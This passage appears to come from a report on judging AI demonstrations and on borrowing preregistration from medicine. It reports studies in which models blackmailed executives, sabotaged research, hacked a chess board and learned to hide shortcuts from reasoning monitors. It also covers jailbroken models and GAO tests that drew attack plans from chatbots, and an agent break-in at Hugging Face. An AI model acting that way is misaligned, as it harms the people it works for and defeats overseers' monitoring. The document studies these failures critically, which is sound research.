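Sacks overstated the case when he called blackmail the only logical result. GPT-4.1 did not blackmail in a fifth of its runs, and o4-mini almost never did in its adapted test. His point about real-world cases is harder to assess. The researchers agreed that they had seen none, and *Good Models, Bad Choices* takes this as a sign that safety training works under ordinary conditions. But nobody has counted how many agents have faced a threat, known a damaging secret and had no acceptable way out. Without that number, the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on how often such agents resort to blackmail.

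Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a more careful criticism. They accept that the models can produce harmful behavior but object that the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it provides little evidence of how often models would do this elsewhere. They note that the researchers acknowledged these features in supplementary material. Anthropic was also open about the setup in its main account. According to Nolan, the company said there that it had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better options.

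Summerfield and colleagues also think that menacing cover stories make ordinary behavior look sinister. Researchers may tell a model to finish a set of problems no matter what and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Testing a harmless version of this conflict would show how much of the result comes from the contradiction alone.

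A broad definition can also inflate a rate. In a study of models playing chess against a powerful program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers' definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which might only be poor play. That may be why *Good Models, Bad Choices* gives higher figures of 88% for o3 and 13.6% for R1.

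The blackmail study included one useful comparison, a version without threats, which shows that the threats made a difference. The comparison can't show what the models would have done if a sympathetic manager had been available to answer an email.

Defenders reply that one case is enough to prove that a behavior can occur. If a company says its model will never act against the business that uses it, a tester may search as long as necessary for a counterexample, and the failed searches don't invalidate it. Contrived tests also help researchers map which conditions lead to which behavior, according to the essay. Defenders are right that tuning the prompt doesn't undo the study's finding that models from several companies would resort to blackmail under some conditions. But the 96% blackmail rate applies only to this scenario, and anyone who repeats the figure should say so.

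### What the researchers learned from it

A follow-up from Anthropic partly supports both the critics and the defenders. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. Summerfield and colleagues had similarly compared models to actors, whose behavior on stage doesn't predict what they do at home. But even if the model was continuing a story, the threatening email would do the same harm to an executive who received it.

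The scenario also helped Anthropic find a gap in the safety training for its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that agents use to act. Adding descriptions of tools to existing training exercises, even tools the model didn't need, substantially reduced misbehavior.

The same research shows how a company could produce a misleading demonstration of safety. Kutasov and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which a model passed up similar opportunities, and the rate fell to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

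But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on other tests that the researchers had kept separate. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A company could run such a model through the blackmail scenario 1,000 times without a failure and publish every transcript. By the rule of three, the failure rate would be below 0.3%, but only in scenarios like that one.

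Anthropic got better results by training on conversations in which people ask the model for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. A much smaller amount raised the test scores just as much, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Because the conversations did not resemble the tests, a good score was better evidence that the model had changed in general.

### Demonstrations for lawmakers

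Some groups demonstrate dangerous AI behavior directly to lawmakers. In January 2024, about 100 lawmakers, congressional staff and others tried out chatbots at a private event on Capitol Hill, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024). In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held an exhibition in a House office building, according to its own account, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). There, a team from MIT demonstrated automated phone attacks that could deceive people on a large scale, according to MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*.

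The nonprofit CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to governments and civil society groups since 2023. It calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Letting people type their own requests prevents the presenter from picking the best output, but the presenter still chooses the model, the software around it and the subject. One CivAI app, which produced instructions for making a biological threat, was not available to the public, so outsiders could not check how it worked.

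In April 2026, House members attended a closed-door session run by NCITE, a counterterrorism research center that works with the Department of Homeland Security. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that the researchers compared models that had their usual safeguards with "abliterated" ones, in which someone had disabled the ability to refuse requests. In research that NCITE gave to reporters, users asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the other gave step-by-step instructions.

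This comparison makes the demonstration more informative than a single alarming answer, because it suggests the missing safeguards made the difference. Lawmakers could also ask their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. He could see that the model had answered, but he could not easily tell whether the plan would work or how much it added to what a search engine would find. The presenters concealed the models' names, which avoids advertising dangerous tools but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

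The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, later ran covert tests on models that do have safeguards, as Mascaro (2026) describes in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a plan for an attack in the US within 12 hours. Two of the plans involved explosives and two involved attacks on the electrical grid. The result matters even if it took many attempts, because a determined terrorist can also keep trying until a system produces a plan. The tests do not show how often the four systems refuse such requests.

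The evidence that these demonstrations change minds is anecdotal, and much of it comes from the presenters. In *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, a TIME newsletter about roughly two dozen private showings, a member of CivAI's team recalls senior congressional staff who were "shocked" by the biological threat app. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* quotes an Arizona official who showed CivAI's material to election officials and often heard, "Oh wow, I really get it now." A presenter who has given 100 briefings is likely to remember the most striking reaction. Nobody appears to have compared the later votes or questions of lawmakers who attended with those of similar lawmakers who didn't.

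Congress sometimes acts after a demonstration, but the demonstration may not be the reason. Senator Maggie Hassan responded to the GAO's findings by announcing hearings for January 2027, but she was already concerned, having commissioned the investigation. NCITE returned to Capitol Hill with another demonstration in September 2026, according to NCITE (2026). However, that month's Senate hearing on "rogue AI" focused mostly on a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in could not be dismissed as the result of a researcher revising a prompt 200 times. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Josh Hawley used the hearing to argue that developers should pay for damage their systems cause.

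### What developers leave out about safety

Developers don't always fully explain real failures. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users soon found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Users had posted the failures publicly, but other developers could not learn which technical or management decisions had led to them.

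Companies hold much of the evidence about harm from AI and have little reason to publish results that make regulation more likely. Casper and colleagues see this as a problem for anyone who wants to delay AI regulation until there is strong evidence of harm. They therefore want governments to begin with rules that uncover this evidence.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers disclose in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They scored coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64.

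Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a developer's report that ignored privacy received a zero for it, but an outside study that ignored privacy did not. The 0.77 may also be too high for release reports, since the paper's quarterly figures average about 0.56. The scores measure detail, so a poor evaluation can still score high if it is detailed.

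The changes over time are more telling because they show developers omitting information they used to publish. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models but only vague ones for its latest release in the study. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. But reporting on bias recovered in the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter in the study.

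In interviews, one person who works for a developer said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about the environment. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The researchers conducted only ten interviews, but these explanations fit the pattern in the reports. Not all gaps in reporting are strategic, since some things, such as privacy, are hard to measure well.

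Model documentation often mentions safety without giving evidence of it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analyzed the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% included information specifically about safety, but this was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any testing or observed failures. More popular models did not have better documentation.

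Companies themselves may not rely on published safety scores, even detailed ones. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they based their safety decisions on internal testing, user logs and feedback, not on published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often publicized safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Five people can't represent the industry, but their accounts are a reason to ask any company that publishes a safety score whether it used that score when deciding to release the model.

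### What a fuller disclosure looks like

A safety claim is much easier to judge when the developer states what it counted. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with human drivers'. The company produces these comparisons itself and chooses which human drivers to include. But it states how many miles its cars drove, and those miles come from regular service, not from trips chosen for a video.

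Such a comparison can be strong evidence about injury crashes, which are common enough to measure. It is weaker evidence about rarer events such as deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death just to show that their rate was below the human average. A count of injury crashes also leaves out dangerous behavior that injures nobody, such as driving into a closed construction site and stopping in time.

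Developers can also disclose their own mistakes. For example, a company might penalize a model in training for taking shortcuts and accidentally apply the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering, too. The model may then stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them. Summerfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can learn to hide cheating this way when developers monitor their written reasoning to prevent it.

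Anyone who monitored this model only by reading its reasoning would see a large improvement. The company could publish the drop in openly discussed shortcuts as a safety success, and the number would be correct. If it also published the number of hidden shortcuts and the cause, other developers would get the kind of lesson Microsoft withheld after Bing Chat. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing error, so this account would be more credible than a favorable result from the same company.

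Favorable results need more support than unfavorable ones. If a company reports that its model never sabotaged safety monitoring, readers need to know how many tests the company ran, how closely they resembled real use and whether the model had trained on anything similar to judge how reassuring that is. Outside evaluators with access to the complete results could check all three.

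## Registering evaluations in advance

Drug companies, like AI companies, run many tests and have reasons to publicize only the favorable results. Medicine's main remedy is the trial registry, a public database where researchers record the plan of a trial before they know its results. Readers can then check whether a published result matches the plan and see that a trial took place even if its results never appear.

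A preregistration is a time-stamped record of a test and its planned analysis, made before the results exist. Registration has probably made published drug research more accurate, but for many trials, researchers still report results late or report different outcomes from the ones they registered. With AI, a company can also secretly run a test in minutes and then register it as if it had not yet been run.

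### What a trial registry records

The US National Library of Medicine has run the registry ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000. An entry gives a trial's purpose, design, locations and rules on who can take part. It also names any secondary outcomes and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will be used to judge whether the treatment worked.

Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because most trials measure many outcomes. If researchers test a useless drug on twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). If they can choose the primary outcome afterward, they can present a false positive as the trial's main finding.

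Two rules made it common to register clinical trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling participants, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* A 2007 US law then required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them and post summary results, generally within a year of the trial's primary completion date. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers owe openness to the people who take part in trials, and that it counteracts the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished.

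### Antidepressants: what journals printed and what companies filed

Researchers can rarely measure how much selective publication exaggerates findings, because they can't see the unpublished results. Antidepressants are an exception because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its own trial records long before the public registry existed. A company seeking drug approval must tell the FDA about every trial it intends to rely on, fix the methods in advance, and hand over the results and raw data.

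Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the medical journals. They examined 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented a positive result anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
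| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 51% were positive.

The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The researchers measured each drug's effect as the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation. This came to 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For the published trials, the FDA's figures averaged 0.37. Unpublished trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way the articles reported their results accounts for the other 0.04. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the disappointing primary outcome.

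Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld their unfavorable results or journal editors had rejected them, but the effect on readers was the same.

An article's abstract can also mislead even when the article gives the right numbers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. Half of the 105 trials were negative or questionable. Of the 77 published in journals, only 15 were reported as negative, and five of those had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. Someone who read only the abstracts would have recognized about 13% of the published trials as failures.

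Reporting improved for later drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials that were not positive, seven (47%) were reported as such in journal articles, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, by the paper's count. Six had no article, and the other two appeared only in a combined analysis that reached a positive result using a different method of handling dropouts. Journal articles exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

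The new rules probably helped improve reporting. After the journals announced theirs, registrations rose by 73% in five months. But antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and years of bad publicity about hidden trials, and Turner and colleagues think reporting might have improved substantially without the rules. Their comparison also includes only 15 recent failed trials.

### Heart trials before and after registration

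*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had entries on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones did.

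Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been able to choose the primary outcome afterward, 48% to 56% of the trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. In fact, the share that used placebos hardly changed, from 60% to 64%.
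- Companies might have become less involved. But companies helped to fund, or supplied drugs for, 23 of the 25 later trials.
- Ordinary heart care has improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the fall.
- The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

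Their list of trials suggests that the fall in positive results may also be partly due to harder tests in the later trials. About half of the earlier trials judged success by measures such as blood pressure or artery width, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But this difference can't explain most of the fall, because among trials that counted such events, about 7 of 14 were positive before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterward.

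The dates weaken the case for registration more, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Those trials' registry entries fixed the outcomes before publication but can't show what the researchers had planned at the start. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the relationship causal, since much else changed around 2000. Their evidence is consistent with registration having stopped researchers from choosing outcomes, but it doesn't show how much of the fall registration caused.

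### Switched outcomes

A registry entry prevents outcome switching only if someone compares it with the article. For *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a team in Oxford made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They accepted a changed outcome if the article declared the change.

Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying that these were new. Some of the 58 trials had only left out a minor measurement, but 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome.

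The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires researchers to declare such changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

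Checking took one to seven hours per trial, but it was accurate. Critics who examined the team's published data found two errors among 756 discrepancies. The team also disclosed that it had added two outcomes to its own study after the study began.

### Late and missing results

Many sponsors of clinical trials do not post results as the law requires. By early 2020, results were due for 4,209 trials under the current US rules. Sponsors had posted them within the year allowed for 40.9% of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8%, according to HealthDay News (2020). DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who reported these figures in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, concluded that compliance was not improving and blamed weak enforcement. By late 2021, the law allowed more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected.

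The FDA usually sends warnings instead. It starts with a preliminary notice and sends a formal one if the sponsor doesn't respond. Califf and colleagues, who include FDA staff, call this method very effective for the trials that receive notices. The FDA sent the latest formal notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

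The law also covers only some of the studies in the registry. ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 500,000 studies, but a preliminary FDA analysis found that the legal requirements apply to fewer than 15% of those that began between 2017 and early 2023. Most early-stage drug trials and studies of behavioral treatments, for example, are exempt.

Laws that require trials to report their results seem to help even when they are poorly enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials, of which 46% had posted summary results on the registry and 19% had released no results in any form after five years. Of the trials covered by US reporting mandates, 77% had posted results. The covered trials differ from the others in other ways, so the mandates may not explain the whole gap.

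### Journals that decide before the results

Under a system called registered reports, a journal reviews a study's question and methods before the researchers carry it out. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Researchers then have little to gain from a positive result, and editors can't reject a negative one for being dull. More than 300 journals offered this option by late 2021, though few leading medical journals did.

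Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers prefer registered reports for testing ideas they doubt or repeating other people's work. But psychologists can't plausibly be right about 96% of what they test. Vaccaro (2026) cites this study in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* as part of the evidence that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results.

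### Running the test first and registering it later

An AI company can run an evaluation in secret and then register it more easily than a drug company can with a trial, because it needs only its own computers. A drug trial takyears and needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, any of whom might notice.

Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 60% of requests, and its maker wants to advertise that it built nine apps out of ten. The agent has a 5% chance of doing that well in a single set of ten attempts. If the company secretly runs twenty sets, it has a 61% chance of getting at least one with nine or more successes. It can then register a plan to make ten attempts, wait a week and publish the set it already has. At $25 an attempt, which is what it cost to build and submit the breathing-exercise app, the 200 attempts would cost $5,000. The time stamp would be genuine, but it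 would prove only that the company registered the plan before it published the results.

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and two colleagues, who questioned preregistration in 2023 on the grounds that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions of an experiment and readers will see only one.

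Vaccaro showed how much the choice of version can matter by asking language models to estimate quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. Such a number, called an anchor, pulls people's guesses toward it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules on extreme answers, for 2,430 versions. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. By choosing among the versions, a researcher could have reported that AI models share this human bias, lack it, or have the opposite one.

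Vaccaro is right that inexpensive tests make selective reporting worse. But registration can't prevent it if the researcher already knows the results, so the registered plan has to cover something nobody can test yet.

### Registering for the next model

A model that doesn't exist yet meets this condition. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), the researchers propose registering a test now and running it on a model that a company releases later. They want to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Scientists who use language models to sort or label data can do this by rewording the prompt or changing the settings. The proposed procedure is:

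1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on existing models.
2. Register all of these, along with a rule that decides which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered test on the first such model.

The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could reject an inconvenient model as unsuitable. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan must also define an invalid answer and state how many would disqualify a model.

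Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that AI had written none of them. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what the diary keepers ate, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

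A dishonest researcher would want to find many AI-written reviews, or to show that people ate less on the second day. The team tried 11 configurations that might produce these false results. One prompt asked the model to consider evidence that a review could be AI-generated. Another described the imaginary diet program as promising. Other configurations added worked examples, raised the temperature or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

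The researchers ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Whenever a configuration hacked one model, they checked whether it also hacked the next model to come out:

| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

They also followed their own procedure, registering the configurations, thresholds and eligibility rule on March 25, 2026. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Of the seven combinations of task and configuration that had hacked the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20.

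The blocking rates have to be compared with a baseline, because most configurations don't hack most models anyway. In the full results for the food diaries, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold. A configuration picked at random would therefore have failed 76% of the time, slightly more often than those that had just worked on another model. A dishonest researcher could learn almost nothing from success on one model about whether a configuration would work on the next. They could learn a little more with the peer reviews, where hacks carried over 26% of the time and only 12% of all combinations were hacks.

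The procedure works mainly because it allows only one try. For 15 of the 18 models with usable answers, a researcher who could search all 11 configurations would have found at least one that gave the false diet result. Five hacks worked on Grok 4.20 across the two tasks, but only one of them had also worked on GPT-5.4. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would therefore achieve little.

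Thomas and colleagues also considered more cunning researchers. Someone who registered the configuration with the strongest effect so far, or the one that had worked most often, would still have failed at least 60% of the time. If the plan allowed only one company's models, the procedure still blocked at least half of the hacks, though these figures are based on few cases. The procedure did not hide real effects either. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model.

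The evidence is limited to two yes-or-no tasks, and most of the false results were small. To pass a conventional significance test on the food diaries, the model would have had to choose the second day in 59% of pairs, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that level. The experiment doesn't show how often a strong, carefully tuned effect would persist in a different model.

### A template that asks about trial runs

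Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents requires researchers to state how many versions of the prompt they have already tested, which models they used during development and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Readers can then treat a prompt chosen from fifteen versions more cautiously than a first draft.

The template also requires details that a researcher could otherwise adjust later: the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the computing budget and the rules for handling refusals. Researchers who plan to test several models must name them all in advance and report on all of them. They can change the plan in response to early results only if the registration includes a rule for doing so. For example, they might register a switch to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. They must also confirm that they have not started collecting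 data.

Vaccaro answers several objections besides the one about cost:

- Researchers can lie about their trial runs. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially if they also share their raw data.
- Strict plans could discourage unexpected discoveries. The template allows any amount of exploration, as long as researchers label it and don't present a surprise as a prediction.
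- One registered version of an experiment is an arbitrary choice among thousands. Researchers can instead register a whole range of versions and a rule for combining the results.
- Preregistration suits only traditional significance tests. A plan can equally specify an estimate or a measure of prediction error.
- Publishing the code is enough, because others can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. Rerunning the final version shows that its result is repeatable, but not how many other versions the researcher tried.

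The answer about lying is the weakest. A university researcher's colleagues and students may know about the discarded prompts. A company's employees may know too, but they have often signed confidentiality agreements. The statement about trial runs therefore depends on the company's honesty, while the next-model procedure works even if the researcher is dishonest.

### What a registered launch demonstration would look like

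A company can't use the next-model procedure for its own launch, because it has the new model long before the public does. It could still register a plan before it finishes training the model, or ask an outsider to draw the tasks after it has fixed the final version. For the bill-splitting agent, the plan might look like this:

| Item | What the company registers |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that customers will get |
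| Tasks | Fifty requests that an outsider will draw at random from a list of 1,000 |
| Attempts | One per request, with a limit of $25 and three hours |
| Success | The app opens and splits five test bills correctly to the cent |
| Human help | None, and any intervention counts as a failure |
| Results | All fifty, whatever they are |
| Video | The run that a random draw selects, even if it fails |
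| Trial runs | The number of earlier attempts, prompts and model versions |

This would solve a problem for honest companies, which currently can't prove that they filmed their only attempt. In the earlier example, if registration reduced the suspected chance of selection from 50% to 10%, a viewer's confidence that the agent is good should rise from 66% to 87%.

Registration would help even more with claims of safety. A company that commits to 300 trials can't quietly run more until it has 300 without a failure, so a record with no failures would keep its statistical meaning.

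The next-model procedure suits demonstrations of danger because the researchers usually don't control the models. Someone who has revised a blackmail scenario hundreds of times could register the final version and run it on the next eligible model from each company. The result would still apply only to that scenario, but nobody could say that the researchers had tuned the scenario until that particular model misbehaved. The prompt would have to stay sealed until the test, as First Proof's answers did, or a company might train its model on the prompt.

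Existence claims don't need to be registered in advance. Independent checks confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it would be no more valid if Alpöge and Anthropic had announced beforehand that they would look for it.

A developer could still evade a registered plan by training the model heavily on requests like those on the list, or by defining success so loosely that an app counts even if it gets the bill wrong. It could also register ten plans and publish the results of only one. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-identical plans and that another, OSF, eventually makes every plan public. But the missing results would embarrass a company only if somebody looked, and in medicine, journals and regulators rarely act on what a registry reveals. A company could also put its registered test only in the technical report and promote an unregistered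 video, which far more people would see.

### Who registers AI tests now

No leading AI developer appears to register its launch demonstrations publicly in advance. Academic AI researchers have barely begun to preregister their studies. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration. NeurIPS, a leading conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main event. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want governments to demand higher standards because companies can exploit unreliable research when lobbying policymakers.

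Some independent testers already make the most important commitments. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of mathematics problems and their spending limit before testing any model.

A developer that registers alone risks having to publish its failures while its rivals show only their best results. Drug companies faced the same problem until journals and the law imposed a common rule. Journals could do this because doctors trust their articles more than a company's brochure. An AI company can post a launch video on its website without an editor's approval, so the pressure would have to come from others, such as agencies and businesses that buy AI systems. A buyer could refuse to consider any success rate unless the seller had registered the test before running it. Leaderboard operators could set the same condition for the scores they publish.

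## Stating how the shown outputs were sampled

In a sampling statement, a company reports how many attempts it made, how it chose the ones it shows, and what people edited or helped with. A company has to register a test before running it, but it can write a sampling statement at any time, even after finishing the launch video. Writing one takes little work because the company already has most of the information. The statement also gives regulators something definite to check. A company that says nothing about its failures can dispute what viewers inferred from the video, but if it writes "7 of 20 attempts worked", it needs evidence for that claim.

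### The eight fields

The right-hand column shows what the company with the bill-splitting app might write.

| Field | What the company states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact model, settings and supporting software, and whether customers get the same | Agent 2.1 with default settings, as sold to customers |
| Prompts | Everything the system received, and how many versions the company tried | The request on screen and four pages of instructions (linked). We tried six earlier versions of the instructions. |
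| Number of attempts | All attempts at the task, the number of successes and the definition of success | 20 attempts, a number we set beforehand. In 7 of them, the app opened and split five test bills correctly. |
| Selection rule | How the company chose the task and the attempt | We tried 12 kinds of app and chose this one. We show the best-looking of the 7 working apps. |
| Edits | Cuts, changes of speed, and anything added or replaced | We cut three hours to two minutes. |
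| Human help | Who stepped in, when, and in how many attempts | An engineer restarted a stalled process in the attempt shown. Nobody helped with the other 19. |
| Cost | Computing and staff time, per attempt and in total | $25 of computing per attempt, $500 in total, and ten minutes of an engineer's time |
| Sponsor | Who paid, or gave the presenter money, access or gifts | We made and paid for this video. |

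Few viewers will read all this, so the most important facts should appear on screen, with a link to the rest. For example, the caption could be "7 of 20 attempts worked. We show the best one, edited down from three hours. An engineer restarted it once."

A product name is often too vague for the first field. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several robot-control models to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. The name "π<sub>0.5</sub>" applies to two of the trained versions. The version in which Cowling retrained the whole part of the model that produces movements succeeded in 130 of 200 episodes, while the version in which Cowling adjusted far fewer of the model's weights succeeded in 4 of 110.

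The statement should also give the company's rule for excluding attempts, because exclusions change the number reported. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated robot test with 200 starting scenes. In five of them, the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. A robot that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5% on the full set. The researchers excluded those five scenes, reported results out of 195, and watched the recording of every claimed success.

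### What 7 successes in 20 attempts means

Seven successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 35%, but the agent's true success rate could be well above or below that. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. It includes every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for the two ends of the range gives the formula in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper that reports its results this way. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the ends are

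[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.35 and n = 20, this is (0.446 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or about 18% to 57%. A viewer who counts the attempt that the engineer rescued as a failure can use 6 successes in 20, which gives 15% to 52%.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, a system that succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts could still have a true success rate as low as about 83%, and reliably distinguishing a 60% rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each system. When Cowling tested some robot models twice under the same conditions, the two results differed by an average of 2 successes in 10, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

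The range of 18% to 57% applies only to repeated attempts at the request in the video. The company chose that request after trying 12 kinds of app, so the agent may do worse on the others. The calculation also assumes that the company decided on 20 attempts beforehand. If it kept going until the results looked good enough to publish, the range will tend to be too high.

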